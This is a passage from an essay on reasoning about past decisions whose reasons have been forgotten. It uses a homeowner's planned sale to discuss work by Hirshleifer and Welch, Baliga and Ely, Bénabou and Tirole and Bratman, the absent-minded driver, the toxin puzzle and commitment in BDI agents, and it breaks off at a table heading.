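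The owner also should not count her present enthusiasm for selling as separate evidence that the plan is right. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction* presents two experiments which suggest that people's attitudes can shift automatically towards what they have done, and that the shift may last after they have forgotten doing it. The owner has spent the summer ringing agents and packing boxes. If she thinks she is twice as likely to feel keen if the plan is right as if it is wrong, her keenness will raise her confidence from 80 to 89 per cent. But if the packing would have made her keen either way, she should stay at 80.

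### Working out what one used to think

The owner's search for her reasons is partly an attempt to learn what she believed in March. In *Reason and the past*, Lawlor (2005) asks how people can know their past thoughts and attitudes when they have no memory impressions to use as evidence. She holds that people infer them, and that whether they infer correctly depends on how rational and consistent they happen to be. Some philosophers have argued that a person's rationality fixes this knowledge. Lawlor rejects their arguments from how thoughts persist and change over time and from practical rationality, and thinks her own account better explains why people sometimes get their past attitudes wrong.

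The owner might reason, "I am careful with money, and a careful person would sell now only if she expected prices to fall, so I must have expected prices to fall." This inference is sensible if she was careful in March and her outlook has not changed since. If she wasn't careful then, she may conclude that she held a belief she never had.

The inference becomes circular if she then uses the result to support the plan. If she assumes that she was sensible, she will find a sensible reason for selling whether or not she had one, so she could end up with a 0.9 chance of success either way. She can use her record of good decisions to guess her reasons, but the 80 per cent already includes that record. The money she has already spent on the plan may also be a clue to her reasons, and she should ask whether it adds anything to the 80 per cent.

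In other work, Lawlor describes how people interpret, sometimes wrongly, the images and phrases that pass through their minds as effects of their attitudes. If the owner keeps picturing the stairs when she thinks about the sale, she may conclude that she decided to sell because of them. But she may be picturing them only because she carried boxes down them this morning.

Reasoning about the question can also change the answer. Sorgiovanni discusses a warning by Nishi Shah and David Velleman about the question "Do I believe this?", which can mean either "Did I believe it before I asked?" or "Do I believe it now that I have thought about it?" Someone who wants to know what she already believed should notice what answer comes to her spontaneously and hold off reasoning about it, because reasoning might change the belief she is trying to discover. The owner would do well to write down what first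 comes to mind about March before she opens the property listings, because afterwards she may not be able to tell what she remembered from what she has just worked out.

When someone infers what she thought in the past, she can be wrong about what she decided as well as why. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that she decided to sell, and thinks that otherwise she decided to stay. Selling is right with probability 0.8 if she remembers correctly and 0.2 if she doesn't. Her confidence in selling should therefore be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77 per cent, before she tries to reconstruct her reasons.

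### Whether the plan is right and whether she will carry it out

If someone asks the owner how sure she is about the sale, she might say "95 per cent" because she expects to go through with it, even if she thinks it only 70 per cent likely that selling is the better choice. Conversely, a smoker may be certain that he ought to stop on Monday but think it unlikely that he will.

The landlord who is holding a flat for her needs to know how likely she is to sell, whether or not selling is wise. She needs the other figure, how likely selling is to be wise, when she decides whether to sign. She can't conclude that selling is a good idea from her certainty that she will do it, because she would feel just as certain if she were following a bad plan out of habit.

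Searching for reasons may also make the owner a worse judge of what she will do. Bortolotti reviews studies in which people analysed their reasons for an attitude and then reported an attitude that poorly predicted their later behaviour. If the owner feels resolute after an evening of listing arguments for selling, she has some reason to doubt that her resolve will last until the buyer arrives with a contract. Bortolotti attributes the problem to ordinary failures of reasoning, such as selective memory and attention, rather than to giving reasons as such. Even so, the owner may feel more confident in her forecast than she has reason to be.

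How confident she must be before selling depends on what she stands to gain or lose. If selling would leave her better off than staying by G if it is the right decision, and worse off by L if it is the wrong one, it has the better expected result when her confidence is above L/(G + L). If G and L are both £40,000, the threshold is 50 per cent. She should therefore still sell if her confidence falls from 80 to 70 per cent, although the expected advantage of selling falls from £24,000 to £16,000.

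Suppose a wrong sale would cost her £120,000, perhaps because she could never afford to buy in the area again, while a right one would still gain her £40,000. The threshold for selling rises to 75 per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, selling has an expected advantage of £8,000. If she has the better memory and fails to reconstruct her reasons, her confidence falls to 70 per cent and selling has an expected loss of £8,000, so if she has to decide at once, she should stay. If she has the poor memory, the same failure lowers her confidence only to 79 per cent, and she should still sell.

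## Agents who remember what they did but not why

The owner reached her 80 per cent by treating her decision as evidence, although she remembered none of the reasons behind it. In *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, Hirshleifer and Welch (2002) study how a similar agent, either a person or a firm, behaves over time when it remembers its past actions but not the reasons for them. They find that in a stable environment, forgetting the reasons makes the agent more likely to follow old policies than full recall would, which they call inertia. In a volatile environment, forgetting can make the agent less likely to follow old policies, which they call impulsiveness.

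In a 2001 working paper, Hirshleifer and Welch describe inertia as the player's optimal response to memory loss, though the player would do better if it still remembered its reasons.

### How forgetting can make an agent stubborn or fickle

The following example is an illustration, not their model. Suppose suppliers A and B are equally likely to be the better one. A buyer reads three independent reports, each right 70 per cent of the time, and chooses A because most of them favour it. She later reads a fourth report, which is right 75 per cent of the time and favours B.

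Suppose she remembers the first three reports. If two favoured A and one favoured B, the report for B cancels one report for A, and the remaining report leaves odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, in favour of A. The fourth report divides these odds by 3, to 0.78 to 1, so she switches to B. If all three favoured A, the odds are 12.7 to 1 and the fourth report lowers them to 4.2 to 1, so she stays with A.

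Now suppose she remembers only that she chose A. The majority of three such reports is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784, so her choice gives odds of 0.784 to 0.216, or 3.63 to 1, in favour of A. The fourth report reduces the odds to 1.21 to 1, so she stays with A however the first three reports divided. A buyer who remembered the three reports would drop A about 25 per cent of the time.

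If the fourth report is right 80 per cent of the time and favours B, it divides the odds for A by 4. The forgetful buyer's odds fall to 0.91 to 1, so she switches to B. She does this even if the first three reports all favoured A, although a buyer who remembered them would still have odds of 3.2 to 1 for A. The forgetful buyer now drops A about 33 per cent of the time, and the buyer with full memory about 24 per cent.

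The forgetful buyer gives every past decision the same weight because she can't tell a narrow one from a unanimous one. Depending on the new report, she either sticks to weak decisions too often or abandons strong ones too often. With the 75 per cent report, she ends up with the better supplier 78 per cent of the time instead of 82 per cent. With the 80 per cent report, she does so 80 per cent of the time instead of 85 per cent.

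A change in the market can have the same effect as a better report. If the fourth report is right 75 per cent of the time, as before, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the better supplier has become the worse one since she chose, her old choice is now right with probability 0.9 × 0.784 + 0.1 × 0.216, or 73 per cent. This is less than 75 per cent, so she switches. A buyer who remembered that all three earlier reports favoured A would still be 84 per cent confident in A before reading the fourth, and would stay with A.

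In this example, the forgetful buyer is inert if the chance of such a reversal is below about 6 per cent, and impulsive if it is between 6 and 21 per cent. Above 21 per cent, even a buyer who remembers a unanimous verdict follows the new report, so forgetting makes no difference. This fits Hirshleifer and Welch's cautious claim that memory loss *can* produce impulsiveness in a volatile environment.

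Welch and Hirshleifer's *Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness* applies the idea to a firm whose manager knows what it did before but not why, perhaps because the people who decided have left. If the environment is stable and the firm had followed a policy for long enough before losing its memory, the manager should generally show inertia. This makes sense because people who knew the reasons for the policy had many chances to drop it and didn't. If the firm had followed the policy only briefly, its past gives little evidence about whether the policy is good, and the manager may be impulsive.

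A policy gains no such support from being kept by people who had already forgotten the reasons for it. In the stable version of the example, the forgetful buyer would have kept supplier A whatever the result of the 75 per cent report. A successor who learns only that she kept A therefore learns nothing about that report and should still put the odds at 3.63 to 1. Ten more buyers like her could keep A for ten more years without improving those odds. Similarly, the fact that the owner kept her plan from March to September supports selling only to the extent that she still remembered her reasons when she heard each piece of news.

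Baliga and Ely (2011) suggest a real example in *Mnemonomics*. When Lou Gerstner took over IBM from John Akers in 1993, he chose to complete Akers's two-year-old restructuring before trying anything else. On their interpretation, the information behind the restructuring had been lost, but the plan still reflected it. That is plausible, though Gerstner might also have kept the plan because another reorganisation would have been disruptive, or because he agreed with it.

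Firms sometimes forget what they did as well as why. Baliga and Ely quote an account of an aerospace division whose managers chose an engineer to become its expert in a new technology. After two waves of management changes, the technology turned out to be critical, but nobody remembered that the division had an expert, and the managers went through the process again. The player in Hirshleifer and Welch's model remembers past actions, so it could have drawn an inference from the earlier appointment.

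### What a sunk cost can reveal

Economics students learn to ignore sunk costs, which are costs they cannot recover. If a half-built hotel will cost £5 million to finish and will then be worth £4 million, the owners should abandon it, however much they have already spent. People often seem to carry on in such cases. Economists call this tendency the Concorde effect, because Britain and France kept investing in the Concorde supersonic jet after they knew it would be unprofitable.

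Baliga and Ely argue that a sunk cost can be useful evidence for someone who has forgotten why she began. In their model, an investor first estimates a project's value, X, and learns the cost of starting it, c₁. If she starts, she later learns the cost of completing it, c₂, and decides whether to go on. She receives X only if she completes the project.

An investor who remembers the project's value, X, should complete it whenever the cost of completion, c₂, is no more than X. The money she spent on starting is irrelevant. Now suppose she has forgotten X but remembers the starting cost, c₁. This is often realistic, because a developer keeps receipts for his spending, but his reasons for expecting a profit may exist only in his memory. The investor knows she would not have paid a high starting cost for a project of low value, so a high c₁ is a sign that X was high.

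Let X* be the lowest value at which she starts a project, and c* the highest completion cost she will later pay. Both depend on c₁. When she decides whether to complete, she should pay up to the average value of the projects she would have started at that cost:

c* = E(X | X ≥ X*)

When she decides whether to start, she should expect at least to recover c₁. A project worth exactly X* just breaks even, so if f is the probability density of the completion cost:

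∫₀^c* (X* − c₂) f(c₂) dc₂ = c₁

The left side is her expected gain from the second stage, given that she will complete the project whenever c₂ is at most c*. Each threshold depends on the other, so she has to solve the two equations together.

Suppose, for illustration, that X and c₂ are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100,000, and are independent of each other and of the starting cost. If starting costs £3,500, the solution is X* = £40,000 and c* = £70,000. If starting costs £16,000, it is X* = £60,000 and c* = £80,000. Spending another £12,500 at the start makes her willing to pay £10,000 more to finish, because she infers that the project was worth at least £60,000, and so £80,000 on average. She is not trying to recover the money.

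Her rule still leads to mistakes that full memory would prevent. After paying £16,000 to start, she will spend £75,000 to finish a project worth £60,000, and will abandon a project worth £95,000 if finishing it costs £85,000. She allows for such mistakes by being choosier about which projects she starts. With full memory, she would have started any project worth more than about £57,000.

Baliga and Ely prove that when X and c₁ are independent, a higher sunk cost always makes completion more likely. The same is true if the investor is naive and starts every project believing she will certainly complete it. They also argue that even a very vague memory of the sunk cost is useful to an investor who does not remember the value perfectly.

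In the house case, suppose the owner finds a receipt showing that she paid £1,500 in March for a roof report that she would have needed only if she were selling. She still knew her reasons for selling then, so the payment suggests that they seemed strong to her. The £1,500 she spent on boxes and cleaning in August doesn't show anything about her March reasoning, because she had forgotten it by then.

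### When a high cost is a warning

A high starting cost can also be a sign that a project is less worth continuing. If the first oil well on a site is expensive to dig, extracting the oil later may be expensive too. Baliga and Ely describe a survey in which petroleum geologists were less willing to continue a project the more dry wells had been drilled. They call the tendency to give up because of a high sunk cost the "pro-rata effect," after the practice of spreading fixed costs over the units a firm sells.

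In their model, the pro-rata effect arises when projects with high starting costs tend to be worth less. A high c₁ then gives the investor reason to think that X was high, because she was willing to pay so much, but also reason to think that X was low, because expensive projects usually have lower values. Either reason can outweigh the other.

Baliga and Ely give an example in which the average value of all available projects is 1/c₁, where c₁ is the starting cost, and the average completion cost is 1. Solving their equations gives a completion threshold of about 3.4 when c₁ is 0.5, 2.9 when it is 1, and 4.3 when it is 3. As the starting cost rises, the investor becomes less willing to complete the project, then more willing. For large projects such as a supersonic jet, her earlier willingness to pay the starting cost is the stronger clue.

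Under these models, a sunk-cost mistake is difficult to recognise from outside. Someone who started an expensive project probably expected a lot from it, so she is more likely to complete it even if she remembers everything and ignores the sunk cost. A researcher who can't measure those expectations may wrongly conclude that the money she spent influenced her. Baliga and Ely therefore tested their theory in a laboratory, where they could set each project's value.

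### An experiment with forgotten values

They recruited 100 MBA students at the Kellogg Graduate School of Management. After ten practice rounds, each student considered 20 projects. Each project was worth 7 or 12 points, and it cost 1 or 6 points to start and 1 or 10 to complete. The value and the two costs were drawn independently, with both possible amounts equally likely.

To make the students forget, the experimenters had them decide whether to start each of 20 projects before returning to complete any of them. At the start of each project, the screen showed two numbers, each 7 or 12, and marked one of them as the project's value. At the completion stage, it showed the two numbers and the starting cost again, but not which number had been marked. If the numbers differed, the student had to rely on memory, but if both were 12, she knew the project's value without having to remember it,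 which gave the experimenters a baseline.

Suppose a project costs 10 to complete, and a student has forgotten whether it is worth 7 or 12. If she paid 6 to start it, she can infer that it is worth 12 and should complete it. She should not have paid 6 to start a project worth 7, because it could only break even, even at the lower completion cost. If she paid 1, she can infer nothing, because she should have started a project of either value. Such a project is worth 9.5 on average, so she should abandon it. The theory therefore predicts more completions after the higher starting cost when students have forgotten the value, and no difference when they know it.

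| Completion rate when completing cost 10 | Starting cost 1 | Starting cost 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value known to be 12 | 90% (118 of 131) | 58% (46 of 80) |
| Value forgotten, either 7 or 12 | 34% (71 of 210) | 43% (40 of 94) |

When agents had forgotten the value, the completion rate was 9 percentage points higher after the higher starting cost. The difference is in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (standard error 7 points, p = 0.18).

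The baseline result did not fit Baliga and Ely's model, which predicts no sunk-cost bias of either kind in people with full memory. Students who knew that the project was worth 12 should have completed it every time, since they could gain 2 points by paying 10. But they were 33 percentage points less likely to complete it if they had paid 6 to start. They seem to have added the sunk cost to the completion cost and decided that 16 was too much.

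Their main evidence is the difference between the two conditions. A higher starting cost reduced completion by 33 points when students knew the value and raised it by 9 when they didn't, a difference of 41 points (calculated before rounding; standard error 9, p < 0.001). If the tendency to add in sunk costs was equally strong in both conditions, limited memory pushed students substantially the other way. But the experiment can't test that assumption, and students who were unsure of a project's value may have focused less on the total cost.

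Baliga and Ely also separately analysed the students who always completed the project when they knew it was worth 12. When these students had forgotten the value, they completed 32 per cent of projects after paying a starting cost of 1 and 50 per cent after paying 6 (p = 0.059). Of the 21 who faced both starting costs, nine completed more often after the higher cost, two less often, and ten equally often. These results give the theory some support, but the group was small and selected.

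The students understood the easy decisions, completing 950 of 960 projects when completion cost 1. But when they had forgotten a project's value, they abandoned more than half of the projects that had cost 6 to start, although they could have worked out that these were worth 12. Few of them seem to have made the inference the theory relies on, or to have trusted their own earlier choices enough to act on it.

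To explain the baseline result, Baliga and Ely suggest that people use rules of thumb that suit their usual circumstances. If a large sunk cost usually signals that a project is going over budget, people may abandon expensive projects out of habit, and turn to a different rule when they notice they have forgotten something. They accept that this explanation goes well beyond their model. The explanation could also fit almost any result, so it needs its own test.

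### Lapses remembered without their excuses

So far, the forgetful agent has used her past actions to learn about suppliers and projects. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) consider people who use their past actions to learn about themselves. Someone who resolves to jog twice a week or to drink only at weekends has nobody to enforce the resolution. Bénabou and Tirole think she keeps it because a lapse would damage her confidence in her willpower and so make later lapses more likely.

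Their explanation depends on forgetting. If she could recall exactly how she felt and why she gave in, she would judge her willpower from those memories, and the fact that she gave in would add nothing. That fact matters because she will remember what she did better than why she did it.

Suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident that she is strong-willed (the numbers here are invented). Strong-willed people drink on a weekday only if there is a special occasion, which happens on 10 per cent of weekdays. Weak-willed people drink on 50 per cent of weekdays, including all the special occasions. On Tuesday, a close friend who is leaving the country offers her a glass of champagne. If she drinks it and later remembers the occasion, she should still be 80 per cent confident, because anyone would have accepted. If she remembers only that she drank on a Tuesday, her odds of being strong-willed fall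 from 4:1 to 0.8:1, which lowers her confidence to 44 per cent.

If she foresees this, she may refuse the champagne, even though it was a good reason for an exception. Bénabou and Tirole argue that this is how useful rules turn into compulsions such as miserliness and workaholism. People become so afraid of looking weak to themselves that they treat every minor choice as a test. In their model, people are more likely to become this rigid when they have little confidence in their willpower, or when they find it hard to check afterwards whether an excuse was genuine.

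Hirshleifer and Welch's player follows an old policy because having chosen it is evidence that it was good. The woman with the champagne may follow her rule even though she knows that this occasion is an exception, because she will not remember later that it was one. Her reason resembles the one Paul gives for keeping a decision about lunch, but on Bénabou and Tirole's account, she would not have this reason if her memory were perfect.

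Bénabou and Tirole cite some evidence that personal rules can be too strict. In one set of experiments, about a quarter of participants who could choose their prize in a draw preferred a treat, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, to cash worth at least as much. They explained that they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on something like rent. This shows that people sometimes want protection from their own thrift, but not that they are thrifty because they forget their motives. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether people keep such rules out of concern for their reputation with themselves.

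### The absent-minded driver

The woman with the champagne doesn't do what seems best on the day, because of what she will forget. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) presents a well-known puzzle in which a driver makes the best plan he can, then seems to have reason to abandon it on the way, although he has learned nothing unexpected.

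A man is driving home at night along a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. He therefore can't plan to take the second exit. If he has to choose between always exiting and always continuing, he should continue, and get 1 instead of 0.

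When he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one, since under this plan he will pass both. Leaving now gives him an even chance of 0 or 4, which averages 2, while continuing gives him only 1, so he now wants to leave. But if he is the sort of driver who leaves when he reaches an exit, this must be the first, and he should continue. The notes *paradox of the absentminded driver* reproduce Piccione and Rubinstein's comment that he wants to change his plan even though he has no new information and his preferences are the same.

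Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. Their case is clearest if the driver may leave the choice to chance. His best plan is to roll a die at each exit, leaving on a 1 or 2 and continuing otherwise, which gives him an average payoff of 4/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when he arrives at an exit, the chance that it is the first is 3/5.

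Suppose he assumes that he will follow the die at any other exit. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4, or 1.6. If he continues and this is the first exit, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1, or 2. If it is the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he gains nothing by departing from his plan.

*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* proposes instead to avoid the paradox by describing decision problems so that no single choice covers two points on the same route. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves concluded that economists must interpret models of imperfect recall carefully.

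Forgetting one's reasons doesn't by itself create the driver's problem. He remembers his plan and his reasons for it, and has forgotten only how far he has got, like Otto reading a reminder to take a tablet that he may already have taken. The driver's change of mind at one exit is therefore also a change of mind at the other, so it can look good on the road and still make the whole journey worse. The owner doesn't face this puzzle, because she knows that she hasn't sold her house yet. Baliga and Ely's investor doesn't face it either. They prove that her best strategy before starting a project is still best for her when she decides whether to complete it, because any change that improved her prospects at that stage would have improved the original strategy too.

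### Repeating a choice with all the information in view

In all these models, a past choice influences the agent because she has forgotten something. Khaw and Zorrilla (2018), in *Deeper Habits*, found that people follow their past choices even when they can see all the information they need.

Twenty-four people played a property game. In each round, a player saw a property, the one-off payment she would get for buying it, and the cash she had left. Every property cost $1 million of play money, and she received more cash at random intervals. The game could end after any round, and the experimenters then paid her for the properties she had bought, but nothing for unspent cash. The best policy is to buy if the payment exceeds a certain level, which falls as her cash increases. Since she could see both the payment and her cash, her previous choice was irrelevant to the best decision. She could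 take as long as she liked, and the computer returned the cursor to the midpoint between the "Buy" and "Pass" buttons after each round, so that repeating a choice took no less effort than changing it.

Over 27,638 rounds, players with the same amount of cash had about 50 per cent higher odds of buying if they had bought in the previous round. That would raise a 40 per cent chance of buying to 50 per cent. When Khaw and Zorrilla estimated the effect separately for each of the 24 players, it was positive for 22 but statistically clear for only eight.

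They explain this as a way of saving mental effort. In their model, a player first decides whether to think about the offer, and if she decides not to, she repeats her last choice. They estimate that players failed to reconsider in about one round in eight, mostly when the offer was unremarkable. Players almost always reconsidered after a very good or very bad offer, when repeating the last choice could lose them a lot. Players also took about 80 milliseconds longer when they changed their choice than when they repeated it, which fits this account.

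Repeating earlier choices cost players little. They earned $12.63 on average, and perfect play would have earned them $13.32. Khaw and Zorrilla attribute only 13 cents of the gap, about 1 per cent of earnings, to this habit, and the other 56 cents to errors that players made when they did think about the offer.

Another explanation is that players' standards drifted. Someone who felt generous for a few minutes and then strict would tend to repeat her choices without relying on the previous one. Khaw and Zorrilla allowed for gradual changes over the course of a game, such as learning and fatigue, but this may not account for shorter swings. The game also differs from carrying out a plan, because buying one property did not commit the player to buying the next.

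Still, given this result, we shouldn't assume that people who stick to an old decision do so because they have forgotten the reasons for it. If the owner keeps to her plan because she has lost her March figures, finding them could change her mind, especially if the case for selling turns out to have been narrow. But finding them might make no difference if she is keeping to the plan to save herself the trouble of thinking.

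## When a plan should be reopened, and what a record of reasons adds

It can be sensible not to reconsider a plan, even when reconsidering would change it. Suppose the owner learns in August that houses like hers sell for about £300 more in October. If she thought it over, she would postpone the sale. But first she would have to spend two days, which she values at £500, finding out whether she could reschedule the van, the flat and the agent. She does better to sell in September as planned. If houses sold for £10,000 more in October, she would do better to reconsider.

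Ideally, someone with a plan would reconsider it only when the benefit outweighs the time and effort of thinking it through. She can't check this every time, because checking takes time too. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits. They reconsider when news strikes them as a problem, and otherwise carry on without having decided to.

He judges these habits by their long-run results. If a habit can be expected to serve a person's rational desires well enough over time, it is reasonable for her to carry on when the habit leads her to, even on an occasion when reconsidering would have been better for her. If it was also reasonable to form the intention, it is reasonable to act on it. The results include the benefits of being predictable. A friend who knows that you rarely reconsider lunch appointments will go further out of his way to meet you, and someone starting a book can justify the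 early sacrifices more easily if she doesn't treat every setback as a reason to rethink the project.

### The charge of rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a difficulty for moral theories that justify rules by their results. Suppose such a theory supports a rule of keeping promises, but breaking one promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good than keeping it. Smart thought that someone who accepts the rule only for its results, and keeps the promise anyway, is guilty of superstitious "rule-worship". The owner could face the same charge. If she values her habit of not reconsidering only for its results, she has no good answer when she can see that following it today will cost her £10,000.

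Bratman replies that someone must reconsider if it is obvious to her that doing so would be worth the trouble and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement. She can rely on habit only in less obvious cases.

That answers the charge, but the answer depends heavily on what is obvious to the plan's owner. If she has forgotten her reasons, she will find fewer cases obvious and have to rely on habit more often. Her habits may have worked well only because she used to remember her reasons.

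### Resolutions and expected changes of mind

An agent may be moved to reconsider by a change in what she wants, as well as by new information, and she may have foreseen that change. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention partly meant to defeat contrary inclinations the agent fears she will have. A smoker who resolves to stop on Monday knows that on Monday she will badly want a cigarette. If that desire were enough to reopen the question, the resolution would be useless.

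Holton's smoker is young and healthy, and no single cigarette will do her much harm. She has no reason to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but she should refuse it if she has resolved to stop today. Her resolution itself seems to give her a reason to refuse, which looks like the bootstrapping that Bratman rejects.

Holton avoids this by separating reconsidering from revising. A resolution gives the smoker a reason not to reconsider in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. Once she does reconsider, her resolution is only one consideration among many, and it may not be enough to keep her from smoking. It works somewhat like Ferrero's exclusionary reasons, except that Holton limits it to pressure from those desires. He also allows exceptions, since someone who resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and is desperately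 thirsty after one, would be stubborn to continue.

Temptation can change beliefs as well as desires. By Monday the smoker may sincerely think that stopping in the spring would be wiser. In an abstract in his *Bibliography*, Holton argues that she can rationally avoid reopening the questions of what to do and what would be best. She is then disposed to change her judgement but has not changed it, so refusing the cigarette does not go against her own view.

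*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues against the mechanism Holton proposes in his later book, where a resolution consists of an intention to act and a second intention not to let temptation overturn the first. It objects that temptation can overturn the second intention just as easily. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) extends the objection to accounts that pair an intention with a desire, since temptation makes the reasons for giving in especially vivid. These objections concern Holton's explanation of how people hold out, and leave open whether it would be rational to hold out if one could.

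In *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, Cohen and Handfield treat resolve as a separate rational capacity, alongside the capacities to judge what is best and to decide accordingly. They imagine a diner who struggles to choose, orders salmon, and knows he will soon see other delicious dishes go past. Changing the order would cause a fuss, and the longer he compares dishes, the less he may enjoy the one he gets. His second judgement would be as fallible as his first, so he has little to gain by reconsidering.

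The diner's case is easier than the owner's because he remembers why he chose salmon and knew that other dishes would tempt him. Suppose the owner finds in September that she has grown fond of the kitchen. If she foresaw this in March and decided to sell anyway, her fondness is a temptation that her decision was meant to withstand. If she never expected to mind leaving, her fondness is something new to consider. Holton's rule treats these cases differently, so she can't apply it if she has forgotten what she foresaw.

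### How the toxin differs from the cigarette

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. A reliable scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will reach her account in the morning. By noon she will already have the money or not, so drinking the toxin will only make her ill. If she knows tonight that drinking it tomorrow would be foolish, it is hard to see how she can intend to.

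The toxin-drinker and the smoker both form an intention that they expect to want to abandon, even if they learn nothing new before the time comes. Yet it seems rational for the smoker to keep the intention and irrational for the drinker to do so. A rule that agents should follow their preferences at the time would permit the smoker to give in, and a rule that they should always carry out their resolutions would require the drinker to drink the toxin.

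Bratman separates the smoker from the drinker by asking what each expects to feel at "plan's end", after which her attitude to the act will not change. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give his no-regret condition in two parts: at plan's end, the agent would be glad if she had kept her resolution, and would regret it if she had not. The smoker meets both parts, since she expects to be glad of having stopped and to regret having given in. The drinker meets neither, because she expects to regret drinking and would not regret having changed her mind once the money was in the bank.

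Edward McClennen argues that Bratman's own theory should lead him to endorse a habit of drinking the toxin. The theory justifies habits of not reconsidering by their long-run results, and only people with a habit of drinking can win the million dollars. Bratman replies with the restriction he used against Smart. At noon it is obvious that drinking is pointless, so the habit no longer settles whether to drink.

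Holton thinks the drinker faces two good rules that conflict. One is to reconsider an intention when its purpose has gone, and hers went when the money arrived. The other is not to reconsider because of a discomfort she expected when she made the resolution. If she does reconsider, she should revise her intention. But if a perverse god gave food and shelter only to people who intended to suffer pointlessly later, Holton thinks parents would reasonably raise their children not to reconsider such intentions. Hinchman objects that the children would still feel like idiots each time they followed through, when they could have kept the reward and avoided the pain.

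Part of this dispute concerns what a person must believe about her later self before she forms an intention. A course handout on Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) distinguishes two principles. The strong one forbids her to form an intention if she thinks she should revise it were she to reconsider it. The weak one forbids this only if she thinks she should both reconsider and revise it. The strong principle would rule out many ordinary resolutions, since a smoker may expect that if she thought about it on Monday, she would judge it best to smoke. The weak principle permits them, provided she should not reconsider.

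In a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet thinks Holton still has to explain why the weak principle permits the smoker's resolution and forbids the drinker's. He suggests that the smoker regards her expected change of mind as a mistake, while the drinker regards hers as correct. The smoker, unlike the drinker, can therefore reasonably hope that her habits will stop her from reconsidering.

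Both Ginet's test and Bratman's depend on the agent knowing what her intention was for. Suppose the owner did take her aunt's £5,000 in April, but by September has forgotten the offer. She remembers deciding to sell, and remembers nothing that counts against it. She may infer that she had good reason, and expect to be glad that she trusted herself. Remembering the offer would have protected her from a bad plan that seems sound to her without that memory.

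### News that no longer looks relevant

Now suppose the owner decided in March to sell because the council planned to build a main road behind her garden, which would have brought noise and cut the value of the house. In August the council cancels the road, and she reads about it in the local paper. If the road was her only reason for selling, the reason for her plan is gone. An owner who remembered her reason would see this at once.

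The owner who has forgotten her reasons may ignore the cancellation, or she may notice that it will please buyers and conclude that she has chosen an excellent time to sell.

She could estimate how likely it is that the road was her reason. Suppose reopening the plan costs her £500 and will save her £40,000 if the cancellation has removed her reason. Reopening is then worthwhile if the chance that the road was her reason exceeds 500/40,000, or 1.25 per cent. If one seller in ten in her area was selling because of the road, she could put her own chance at 10 per cent, which is well above that threshold. Reopening would then have an expected net benefit of £4,000 − £500, or £3,500.

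Most news is less suggestive than that. Suppose that over the summer she reads thirty other items about schools, bus routes, taxes and mortgage rates, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having removed her main reason. None of them passes the test, so she will ignore them all if she considers them one at a time. But together they leave a 30 per cent chance that her reason has gone. A single review of all thirty in September would have an expected net benefit of 0.3 × £40,000 − £500, or £11,500. Even if she could recognise the problem in only half of such cases, the review would be worth £5,500.

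This favours a review on a set date over reacting to each piece of news. The best date is shortly before a step she can't undo, such as signing the contract, because she will have as much of the summer's news as she is going to get and can still stop. In the review she should still count her March decision as evidence.

Some general triggers can prompt the owner to reconsider between reviews, such as news of a flaw in her title to the house. Cariani proposes another trigger, which he designed for artificial agents. The agent reconsiders when an option incompatible with the plan is valuable enough on a dimension that takes almost no effort to check. The owner could tell at a glance that a tenant's offer of twice the usual rent was high, without working out whether letting the house would be better overall.

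Such triggers often detect the effects of a change rather than the change itself. If the road's cancellation pushes up asking prices in her street by 10 per cent in a month, she can notice that without remembering the road. Higher prices make the house more valuable both to sell and to keep, so they give her a reason to reconsider without settling what she should do. Cariani points out that a trigger has to take less effort than full deliberation, or there would be no point in having one, and that it will therefore sometimes be wrong. The owner's general triggers will miss changes that mattered only to her. If she was selling because the road would have cut off her walk to her sister's house, its cancellation may not affect prices at all.

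### Goals that come with an escape clause

People who design artificial planners have had to specify exactly when a program should drop a plan. Bratman thinks they can worry less than he does about rule-worship. A designer can work out which strategy for reconsidering plans gives the best long-run results and build it in, even if it occasionally makes the machine persist when stopping would obviously be better. The machine just follows the strategy that the designer chose by reasoning about results. Bratman's point would be weaker for a machine that could question whether to follow the strategy in a particular case.

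Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, built the reason for a goal into their definition of commitment. An agent has a persistent goal p relative to a condition q when:

- it has the goal that p will become true, and believes that p is false now; and
- it will not drop this goal until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

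For the owner, p is "the house is sold" and q is "the road will be built". If she learns that the council has cancelled the road, she can drop the goal. The definition doesn't force her to, and she may have other reasons to sell by then. If we delete q, she can drop the goal only when she has sold the house or believes she never will. Cohen and Levesque call this kind of commitment fanatical. Forgetting the reason for a plan can have the same effect, even on someone who wasn't fanatical when she made it.

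The condition q can be short. An agent that stores "relative to the road being built" will know when it may drop the intention, even if it has deleted the traffic forecasts and its calculation of how the noise would affect the price.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, 1991) compares three commitment strategies for agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI).

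| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | After the road is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
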